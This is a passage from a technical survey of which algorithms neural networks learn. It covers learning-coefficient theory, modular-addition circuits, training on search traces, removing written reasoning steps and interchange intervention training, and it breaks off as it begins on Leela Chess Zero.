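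$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near the solution. It works like a count of effective parameters and is smaller when many changes to the weights leave the outputs almost unchanged.

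For example, suppose a model has two weights, each ranging over an interval of length 1 around zero. If the loss near one solution is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, both weights have to be close to their best values, and the integral is about $\pi/n$. If the loss near another solution is $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, and the integral is about $\sqrt{\pi/n}$. Both solutions fit perfectly, but $\lambda$ is 1 for the first and ½ for the second. With 10,000 examples, the region around the second solution has about 56 times as much posterior probability as the region around the first.

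In general, when two solutions have equal loss, the ratio of their probabilities grows roughly as $n^{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}$ in favor of the one with the smaller $\lambda$. This comparison can distinguish algorithms that compute the same function, because their outputs can respond differently to small changes in the weights.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, worked this out for Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. They suppose that a universal machine, which can run any program, sometimes misreads the program it is running. The weights are the probabilities of each kind of misreading, so an ordinary program is a point where these probabilities are all zero. How the loss rises around that point depends on which misreadings, alone or in combination, lead to wrong answers. A program that corrects its own errors can tolerate single misreadings, which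 lowers the upper bound on $\lambda$. Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different values of $\lambda$, and with enough data the posterior favors the one with the smaller $\lambda$.

This shows that a preference between equivalent algorithms is possible in principle, but not that search has a smaller $\lambda$ than heuristics in a chess network. The formula also omits smaller terms, which Murfet and Troiani expect to matter for programs. It describes Bayesian updating, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent.

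### Memorizing tasks or learning a general method

The best-studied competition between two solutions comes from in-context learning, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus noise. Each task is a set of weights, which is hidden from the network. Each sequence uses one task from a fixed set of $M$, and the network predicts each $y$ from the pairs before it.

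One good predictor memorizes the $M$ tasks. It checks how well each task fits the pairs so far and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better. Another, ridge regression, ignores the list and estimates the hidden weights directly:

$$\hat{t} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the pairs so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression also works on new tasks. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for every finite $M$, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor when there were few tasks and like ridge regression when there were many.

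Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up matching the memorizing predictor, those trained on 362 or more matched ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 fell in between. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression early in training, then moved away from it as they specialized in their training tasks.

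The free-energy formula offers an explanation for this detour. If a simple solution has a higher loss by $\Delta L$ and a smaller learning coefficient by $\Delta\lambda$, the posterior favors it as long as

$$\Delta\lambda \log n > n\,\Delta L$$

Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, training favors the more accurate solution once $n$ is large enough. Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for their trained networks by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly near the solution. The estimates for memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks at which the detour first appeared, as they should if the explanation is correct.

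Above 32 tasks, the estimates for memorizing networks unexpectedly stopped rising. The formula also implies that every network trained on a finite list of tasks eventually memorizes it, but networks trained on many tasks kept behaving like ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian updating as possible reasons. Their measurements also compare solutions with different losses. Comparing estimates for two networks with equal loss but different algorithms would test more directly whether $\lambda$ determines which algorithm training favors.

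*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) gives a related account, which models a transformer as a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, weighted by the posterior probability of each. That probability depends on how well the predictor fits the data and on its complexity, measured by the compressed size of its code. The account failed when there were few tasks and they were 16-dimensional. The two predictors performed almost equally well and had code of about the same size, so the account predicted no strong preference, but the transformers leaned toward memorizing. When the losses are nearly tied, the prediction depends mostly on the complexity measure, and here the length of a program written by people was a poor guide to what was simple for a transformer.

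*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares transformers with four predictors, two that memorize and two that generalize. During training, the loss repeatedly leveled off near the loss of one of these predictors. The paper calls the corresponding regions "algorithmic phases". However, it assigns networks to phases by comparing outputs, as Carroll and colleagues did, so networks in the same phase may implement different algorithms.

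### Is search the simplest solution?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a bias toward simplicity could favor networks that search. A program that plays chess by trying moves and comparing the results fits on a few pages, yet it specifies a move for every position. Listing those moves as separate rules would take far more space.

They also give a toy model. Suppose training can supply a total of $P$ bits of improvement. It spends $x$ of them on a general search procedure, which then contributes $f(x)$ bits to performance in every situation. It spreads the rest over $N$ kinds of situation, which it has to tune separately. Performance in each situation is then

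$$\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x)$$

For example, if $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the best choice is $x = N^2/4$. That is 1 bit for two kinds of situation, 100 bits for 20 and 900 bits for 60, so the more varied the task, the more bits should go to search.

A good heuristic applies to many situations, whereas the model assumes that tuning for one kind of situation is useless in the others. $N$ should therefore count the separate rules that a network needs, which may be far fewer than the kinds of situation. A practical chess search also needs a way to score the positions where it stops, and this consists largely of heuristics. The fair comparison is therefore between a large set of heuristics and a similar set with a search added. The search takes little extra code, but it doesn't replace the heuristics.

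Fixed depth weakens the argument further. An ordinary program stores the instructions for one step of search once and repeats them in a loop. A standard feed-forward network has separate weights in each layer, so it has to learn the step again in every layer that performs it. A recurrent network reuses its weights, so it can learn the step once. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on computing time to discourage internal search, because rules worked out during training are faster to apply. Most training includes no such penalty, but the number of layers still sets a hard limit on how many steps a feed-forward network can run in sequence.

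In the grid task, which algorithm training favors depends on the training layouts. If training includes only the 667,648 layouts on which the one-cell rule works, the rule makes no mistakes, and it is shorter than breadth-first search and takes only one step. A search would have to handle routes of up to 16 moves in some layouts outside the training set, but training would not reward that ability.

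If training includes all 8,388,608 layouts, the one-cell rule is wrong on at least 7/16 of them. In those layouts, both cells next to the start or both cells next to the goal are blocked, so the right answer is "none", which the rule never gives. Adding exceptions for blocked cells and for dead ends of every shape would make the rule much longer, whereas breadth-first search needs no exceptions. The full table also makes no mistakes, but it takes up 16.8 million bits. If the search program took 1,000 bits and 500 steps, and the table needed one step, a penalty on time would favor the table only if it exceeded about 34,000 bits per step.

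Between these extremes, the amount of data matters too. Suppose the one-cell rule gives the wrong answer on 0.1% of the training layouts, each mistake adds one unit of loss, and $\lambda$ is larger by 100 for a network that searches. By the free-energy formula, the posterior favors the rule up to about 1.4 million examples and the search after that. These numbers are invented, but they show why rare failures may not be enough for training to replace a simple rule with search.

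The graph experiments of Saparov and colleagues are consistent with this, since their transformer learned path merging from data that made the usual heuristics useless. The argument that training favors search is therefore strongest when the data are varied, heuristics often fail, and the architecture can easily repeat a step. Chess data are varied, but heuristics often work in chess, so the argument gives no clear prediction for a chess network.

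### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can compare the algorithms networks learn for it. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as with hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used $p = 59$ and found two algorithms among networks that answered every test question correctly.

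Both begin by placing each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point

$$E_a = (\cos w a,\; \sin w a), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. A network uses several circles with different values of $k$.

The Clock method adds the angles of the two points. It does so by multiplying their coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
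$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. On an ordinary clock face with $k = 1$, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is the position of 1.

The Pizza method averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

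This point lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum. The network then has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The final score is approximately

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

For 10 and 3, the average lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way out from the center. Doubling 15° gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, such as 10 and 4, because their average is the center, which has no angle. With $p = 59$ no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close on another.

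Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which weights every input equally. They measured "gradient symmetry", or how similarly small changes to each of the two numbers' representations affect the scores. The effects are the same for a method that uses only the average of the representations. They also measured "distance irrelevance", which is low if the correct answer's score depends strongly on the difference $a - b$, as in the Pizza formula.

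| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

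They then trained many networks with attention between these extremes and found a fairly sharp boundary. Networks mostly used the Clock method above a certain attention strength and the Pizza method below it. In wider networks, the boundary lay at stronger attention. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that attention can easily multiply one input by a quantity computed from another, which the Clock requires. The other layers can easily compute absolute values, which the Pizza requires, and they benefit more from extra width than attention does. The data and the function were the same throughout, so the difference in method came from the architecture.

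Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, and many used neither. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular representations as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained successfully met their criterion for circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The boundary between Clock and Pizza applies only to the networks with circles.

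Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, later explained how a Pizza network doubles the angle. Each unit contributes a thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} r\!\left(\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right) \cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

where $r$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In the network they studied most closely, the units' sum came within 3% to 5% of the exact area.

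They also found that the network's overall scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with $R^2$ values (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 and 0.86. The units respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, and this response compensates where the Pizza method is weak. A network can therefore average its inputs and still produce scores that look as if it had added the angles. The full list of scores carries much more information than the answer alone, but it can still suggest the wrong method.

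### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a remainder into smaller ones. For example, you can identify any number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because no other number in the range has both remainders.

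Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups. A unit tied to one circle is active when the answer is in a set of neighboring numbers on that circle. Another circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so its units pick out a different set. With enough circles, only the correct answer fits all the sets well. They prove that a number of circles proportional to $\log p$ is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest. In transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, the number of circles grew roughly as $\log p$.

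They compare an abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a linked list or in a queue. On this view, multiplying coordinates and averaging points are implementation details, whereas Zhong and colleagues treat them as part of the algorithm. The two groups can therefore agree about everything that happens in a network and still disagree about how many algorithms there are.

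A description can also be too coarse to be useful, and how much detail it needs depends on what someone wants to predict. "Produce the correct remainder" covers every successful network, including one that stores all 3,481 sums in a table. McCracken and colleagues' description is more informative, because it predicts how many circles a network needs and which answers make a unit active. But it can't predict which pairs of numbers will give weak scores, because that depends on whether the network averages its inputs.

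The same is true of search. At a coarse level, breadth-first search and path merging both find a route by following connections, but at a finer level they are different algorithms. Comparing what candidate moves lead to is a fairly coarse criterion, so two chess networks could both meet it while looking ahead in different ways.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger objection, which concerns the facts as well as the level of description. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the units just after attention. If the Clock network had already added the angles, the units' inputs should trace a circle. In both networks the inputs filled a disc, as averages of points on a circle do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. The researchers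 also compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found almost no difference between those with constant and those with ordinary attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations first, did learn a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut).

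This challenges the original labels, but the measured differences in gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance still need an explanation. Yip and colleagues' result may explain these differences, since extra frequencies can make an averaging network's scores look like the Clock's, but they showed this only for networks with constant attention. Modular addition is among the most closely studied tasks in this field, yet researchers who examined the same published networks still disagree about whether one of them multiplies or averages.

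### Arithmetic from many heuristics

Addition has a short general procedure, which children learn as adding columns and carrying. If training favored the shortest procedure that covers many cases, we might expect large language models to use this one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for it in several language models. They used causal interventions to find the parts of each model that matter for basic arithmetic, then examined individual units in those parts.

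Nikankin and colleagues found a small share of units that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that go with it. No single unit computes the sum. For 47 + 36, for example, one unit might support every answer from 80 to 89 and another every answer that ends in 3, so only 83 would get support from both. They concluded that an unordered collection of such heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy on these arithmetic problems, and that it was already the main source of accuracy early in training.

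This is evidence that training doesn't necessarily find a short procedure just because one is available. It is weaker evidence about search, because addition doesn't require comparing alternatives, and a language model learns arithmetic as a small part of a much larger task. Whether the network is using one algorithm or many also depends on the level of description. Units that each narrow the answer to a range or a final digit resemble the approximate groups in McCracken and colleagues' account, where combining many partial clues counts as one algorithm.

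## Training on the steps of search as well as its answers

Besides an answer, breadth-first search on the grid task produces a record of which cells it visited and in what order, which engineers can add to the training target. They can train a network to write out this record before its answer, as language models write out their reasoning. They can also train activations inside the network to behave like the search's variables, such as the set of cells reached so far. Training on written steps is more common because it only requires longer training examples.

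### Copying a search one step at a time

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, trained networks on the intermediate results of breadth-first search in mazes of up to 32 × 32 cells. Each time the search spread one step further, they took a snapshot of the whole grid, recording which cells the search had visited, which move had led to each, and, once the search had found the goal, which cells lay on the route back. A network learned to predict each snapshot from the previous one. At test time, a program fed the network its own output until the agent's cell was marked as part of the route, then made the move recorded there.

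In new 32 × 32 mazes, a network trained only on the moves never reached the goal, though it succeeded almost every time in the mazes it had trained on. Procedure cloning reached 100% accuracy on unseen mazes. A third network predicted the snapshots as a side task, separately from the move, which helped in smaller mazes but not in the 32 × 32 ones. Apparently, the network had to derive the move from the search steps, not just learn to predict both.

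This design determines much of the algorithm, because the sequence of snapshots is a breadth-first search and the program reads the move off the last snapshot. It doesn't determine how the network computes each snapshot from the one before, but that matters little because the task is so simple (mostly marking the open neighbors of marked cells). However, programmers wrote the loop and the stopping rule, so the network learned only one step of the search.

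Yang and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search on a set of miniature Atari games. The full search was too complicated to record, so they kept only the best line of play from the final tree and an image of the game at the end of that line. The network learned to predict that image and then the moves leading to it, in reverse order. It scored better than networks trained on moves alone, and it coped when its actions were randomly repeated, a condition in which the tree search did badly. But the record left out every alternative the search had rejected, so a network could reproduce it without comparing alternatives.

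### Search written out as text

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers to write out a whole search by $A^*$, a standard route-finding algorithm, before giving the finished plan. $A^*$ keeps a list of places it has found but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest total of steps taken to reach it and estimated steps remaining. The written trace has a line each time a place is added to the list or explored, with its coordinates and both step counts.

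When $A^*$ broke ties in a fixed way, each maze had only one correct trace. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the trace-trained networks reproduced the trace and plan, thousands of tokens long, without a single mistake. Networks trained on plans alone did much worse when they had 100,000 training examples or fewer. The difference was smaller on 200 test puzzles in Sokoban, the box-pushing game:

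| Parameters | Training target | Puzzles solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Plan | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Trace and plan | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | Plan | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Trace and plan | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Plan | 96.5% | 92.2% |

A perfect trace is strong evidence that the network and $A^*$ go through the same sequence of written operations, but it does not show how the network computes each one. To write which place the search explores next, for example, the network has to find the lowest total on the list. It could do this by comparing all the totals or by using a rule such as "usually a place that has just joined the list, one step nearer the goal". Matching outputs therefore does not fix the algorithm within each forward pass either, although smaller steps leave less room for alternatives.

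Traces can also leave out the most informative part of a search. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on traces of 12 search strategies for the number puzzle Countdown. The traces recorded the current state, the goal, the order of exploration, the backtracking and the checks for success. The researchers deliberately left out the heuristic scores and the reasons for discarding options, expecting the network to form its own versions, which later training could improve. The network solved 51.3% of new puzzles, compared with 25.7% for one trained on correct solutions alone, even though only about 57% of the traces reached a solution. The states it visited overlapped most with those of one depth-first strategy, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it didn't mainly follow any single strategy. Because the traces omit the evaluation of states, they can't show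 whether the network evaluates states at all.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, found that training on search traces can tie a network to the search's method more closely than is useful. In Countdown, a network trained on traces of a depth-first search tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as that search. A network trained only on correct solutions needed no more than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve, and its successes matched the search's much less closely. The comparison is rough because a "mistake" was a dead end for one network and a whole failed attempt for the other. With equal computing time, the solutions-only network did better in Countdown and the trace-trained network did better in Sudoku. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the Countdown traces, the trace-trained network roughly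 caught up, which suggests that it could do that step without writing it.

Further training on traces selected for their results can stop a network from imitating the search algorithm. Lehnert and colleagues had their smallest trace-trained network generate 32 traces for each training puzzle, then trained it on the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan. After three rounds, it solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, with traces 26.8% shorter on average than those of $A^*$, and they report that it no longer imitated $A^*$.

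### Correct answers after invalid steps

Let $x$ be the problem, $z_1, \dots, z_L$ the written steps and $y$ the answer. The training loss is

$$-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(z_\ell \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{\ell-1}) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_L)$$

The last term rewards the right answer whether the network gets it from the steps or directly from the problem. A network could therefore have zero loss on both the steps and the answer and still work like the grid program that runs a full search, discards the result and applies the one-cell rule.

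In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how closely plans depend on traces. They trained transformers on $A^*$ traces for 30 × 30 mazes and wrote a program to check every line of each trace the networks generated. One network, trained on mazes without loops, found a valid plan in 79.9% of new loop-free mazes, and 97.7% of those plans followed a valid trace. A network trained on mazes with randomly placed walls found a valid plan in 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, and 81.1% of those plans followed a valid trace. In a separate experiment on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the valid plans followed a valid trace. The original networks of Lehnert and colleagues also produced valid plans after invalid traces. The check is strict, since one wrong line invalidates a trace that may otherwise contain most of a search.

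Another experiment paired each training maze with its own correct plan but the trace of a different maze. The resulting networks never wrote a valid trace. Yet on loop-free mazes, a network trained this way found a valid plan 83.3% of the time, slightly more often than the network trained on correct traces. A network trained on plans alone did so 10.0% of the time. On mazes with random walls, the network trained on swapped traces found a valid plan 89.1% of the time.

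The written search isn't a search of the maze these networks are given, so they can't be getting their plans from it and must compute them in their forward passes. One possible explanation for the benefit is that each written token adds another forward pass, whatever the token means. A network trained on correct traces may still use what its traces say.

Arithmetic gives a different result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial word problems in which a program can check which quantities each step should use. Networks trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems of familiar length. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. With correct traces, accuracy at fifteen operations was 98.8%. So the networks could handle short problems without useful written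 steps, but they needed the information in those steps for long ones.

Steps can retain that information even when they no longer make sense. Lightly scrambling the training traces barely changed accuracy, even on problems longer than those in training, although none of the resulting traces passed the check. With clean traces, 31.6% of the correct answers to the longest problems still came after invalid steps. More than half of these invalid traces had no error in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily miss. Puduppully and colleagues caution that their check tests whether the steps form a valid derivation, not whether they reflect the computation behind the answer.

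Nwadike and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers should judge reasoning by its written steps, because a final answer does little to show where a solution went wrong. They want the steps to be faithful as well as valid. A program can check validity, but faithfulness needs a different test, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, can widen the gap between finding valid plans and producing valid traces. After such training, the network for mazes with random walls found valid plans 89.1% of the time, up from 56.2%, but the share of those plans that followed valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

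### Removing the written steps

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained networks to write out steps and then gradually took the steps away. Their networks simulated finite automata, mostly counters that start at 0, add each symbol they read and keep the remainder after division by $n$. With $n = 3$ and the symbols 2, 1, 2, 2, the counter passes through the states 2, 0, 2 and 1. They compared three kinds of training:

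- On answers alone, the network had to give the last state immediately.
- With written steps, it wrote every state in order.
- With removal, it began by writing every state. The training examples then dropped the first state, later the second as well, and so on until only the last was left.

In the main experiments, four-layer transformers read 15, 20 or 25 symbols. Each setting had 30 runs, and a run counted as a success if it was more than 95% accurate on new sequences. Training on answers alone failed, but training with written steps succeeded, with little or no drop on sequences from an unfamiliar distribution. Removing the steps often produced networks that answered immediately and were still accurate on familiar sequences, including for an automaton that tracks the order of three objects. But these networks were much less likely to succeed on the unfamiliar sequences. In two runs that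 Tsilivis and colleagues followed closely, accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences fell as more steps were removed.

The shallow networks of Liu, Ash and colleagues made errors on totals that were rare in training, and the same probably happened here. For the counter with $n = 3$ and 25 symbols, about 96% of training sequences add up to between 17 and 33, while about 99% of the unfamiliar sequences, which favor large symbols, add up to more than 33. A network that writes its steps avoids the problem because each step adds just one symbol to one state. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that a shallow network has to learn the remainder for many symbols at once.

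One might expect the removed steps to continue inside the network, one layer after another. Several results count against this:

- Four layers are too few to replay 15 or more steps at one step per layer.
- Some one-layer networks also succeeded.
- Among networks with about the same number of parameters, wide ones with four layers succeeded more often than narrow ones with 25, although only the latter had a layer for each of the 25 steps.

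The last comparison is the weakest, because deep, narrow networks may be harder to train. The successes with too few layers are stronger evidence, and they fit the earlier proof that automata have shallow shortcuts.

The choice of $n$ also affected learning by removal, though it made no apparent difference with written steps. Counters with $n = 11$ or $13$ were harder to learn by removal than those with 14, 15 or 16, although they have fewer states. Tsilivis and colleagues note that the Chinese remainder theorem lets a network split a counter with $n = 12$ into two smaller ones, with $n = 3$ and $n = 4$, but not a counter with a prime $n$. They prove that such splitting allows a narrower transformer, and conjecture that this makes the task easier to learn. Since prime $n$ caused trouble only after the steps were removed, removal probably did more than speed up the written method.

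The order of removal also affected the outcome. On three counters, removal from the beginning worked in about a third of runs, while removal from the end always failed. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is because removal from the end keeps changing the position at which the network must combine many symbols.

They also trained networks on examples with varying numbers of written steps, with a marker in the input for the length of the answer. A single network could then either answer immediately or write every state, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar sequences when it wrote the states. The same weights can therefore compute one function in two ways.

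### What "internalization" means

Tsilivis and colleagues call this process internalization and describe it informally as carrying out the same procedure in far fewer steps. Their formal definition requires less. Let $h_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ and $P(h_\theta)$ a slower system that runs it repeatedly, for example to write out steps. A network with new weights $\theta'$ internalizes the slower system if, for every input $x$,

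$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Time}_{\text{new}}(x) < \mathrm{Time}_{\text{slow}}(x)$$

The definition compares outputs and running times but not the steps taken. A network could meet the definition by storing every answer, if it had enough room.

Tsilivis and colleagues apply the definition to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which trained a network to match the output of its own tree search. Under this definition, a network that matched this output on every position would have internalized the search, even if it relied entirely on heuristics and did no search internally.

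The trained transformers don't meet the definition, because they fail on unfamiliar inputs. A looser definition requires only that the two systems have nearly the same average loss on a given distribution, which is possible even if they make different mistakes.

### Exact answers for parity

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for one task, removing the written steps can preserve the answer on every input. The input is a string of $d$ bits, but only $k$ of them matter, and the network has to discover their positions $i_1, \dots, i_k$. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those $k$ bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The written step $z_t$ is computed the same way from only the first $t$ of those bits. When many bits matter, the task is believed to be too hard for gradient-based training to learn from answers alone.

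The proof concerns a simplified one-layer transformer. It forms a weighted sum of the input bits and any steps written so far, then applies a fixed function $\sigma$ that equals 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers and is linear in between. Given enough examples and training time, both polynomial in $d$, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the network first learns to write every step correctly. After the last step has been removed, the network gives the right answer directly for all $2^d$ inputs.

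Each stage of removal adds one more relevant bit to the sum, until the network computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(-(x_{i_1} + x_{i_2} + \dots + x_{i_k})\big)$$

The result is exact because $\sigma$ is already correct for every whole number, including totals that did not appear in training. Training only has to find the weights, which the procedure rounds to whole numbers after each stage to remove small errors. The transformers in the experiments had to learn their own version of $\sigma$ from examples, which Tsilivis and colleagues consider the main reason the models' accuracy fell on unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the designers supplying $\sigma$.

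The proof also shows that the network's method changes during training. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. At first, the network combines each bit with the result of the previous step and writes 1, 1, 0, 1. By the end of training, it adds all four bits, gets 3, and outputs 1 because 3 is odd. Both methods compute the same function, but only the first computes the intermediate parities.

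### Training the internal states

To constrain what happens within a forward pass, a loss has to involve the network's activations. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, interchange intervention training. The designer chooses an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. Training then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the activations of the part assigned to a variable from the source run into the base run. The training target is the answer the algorithm would give on the base input if that variable had its value from the source input.

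Their smallest example is a network for logical AND, which should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two internal units:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The chosen algorithm stores $x_1$ in one variable and $x_2$ in another, then checks that both are 1. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), and we copy over the first variable. The algorithm now holds two 1s and answers "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false".

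The network and the algorithm give different results on 6 of the 32 possible swaps. After one training update, they match on all 32, and the network's ordinary answers don't change.

For a variable $V$ assigned to the activations $\Pi(V)$, the loss is

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \ell\big(\mathrm{Swap}(\text{algorithm}, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{Swap}(\text{network}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

where $b$ and $s$ range over pairs of base and source inputs, and $\ell$ penalizes differences between the two outputs. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that swapping the assigned activations always has the same effect on the answer as swapping the algorithm's variable.

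On larger tasks the loss doesn't reach zero, so the paper reports the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. In one task, the input is four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the others is the answer. The test used combinations of digit and position left out of training. Ordinary training gave 0% correct answers and 20.6% agreement on swaps, while interchange training gave 93.9% correct answers and 94.9% agreement. A third method trained the network so that a simple classifier could read the variables from its activations. Activations can contain a value that the rest of the network doesn't use, and this method did no better than ordinary training, with 0% correct answers and 20.5% agreement.

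The gap between correct answers and matching internal states was clearer in a language task. BERT, a language model, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. After training on extra examples built with the algorithm's help, it answered perfectly, but its agreement with the algorithm on swaps was very low. Interchange training brought both accuracy and agreement close to 100%.

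Unlike a written trace, this method fixes how the answer depends on chosen internal states, but it doesn't fix how the network computes those states. In the digit task, for example, the algorithm's variables were the four digits, and the training didn't determine how the network recognized each one. The guarantee also holds only for the chosen assignment of variables to activations, and researchers dispute whether such a match identifies a network's algorithm.

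The designer has to know the algorithm in advance and find a suitable place in the network for its variables. In the digit task, assigning them to layers near the output was ineffective. In the language task, assigning them to the first few layers gave lower accuracy than assigning them to the sixth or later layers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), a medical application of the method, also warns that different assignments can give different results. The number of possible swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs, so on realistic tasks training and testing can cover only a sample of them.

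For breadth-first search on the grid, a designer might assign each successive layer the set of cells reached after one more move. Some routes take 16 moves, so this would need at least 16 layers. Chess is much harder, because AlphaZero's tree search examines far too many positions to assign to separate parts of a network. The designer would have to choose a much smaller search. The trained network would be evidence that a network can carry out that search, but not that networks trained on moves alone do so.

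## What has been found inside networks that play chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero is useful for studying what a network learns by imitating a search, because its builders follow AlphaZero's method and train its policy to match the visit counts of a tree search. The version researchers have examined most closely learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. It is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. The last step scores each move from the activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches (its target square). Researchers can therefore investigate where the network keeps information about a particular move.

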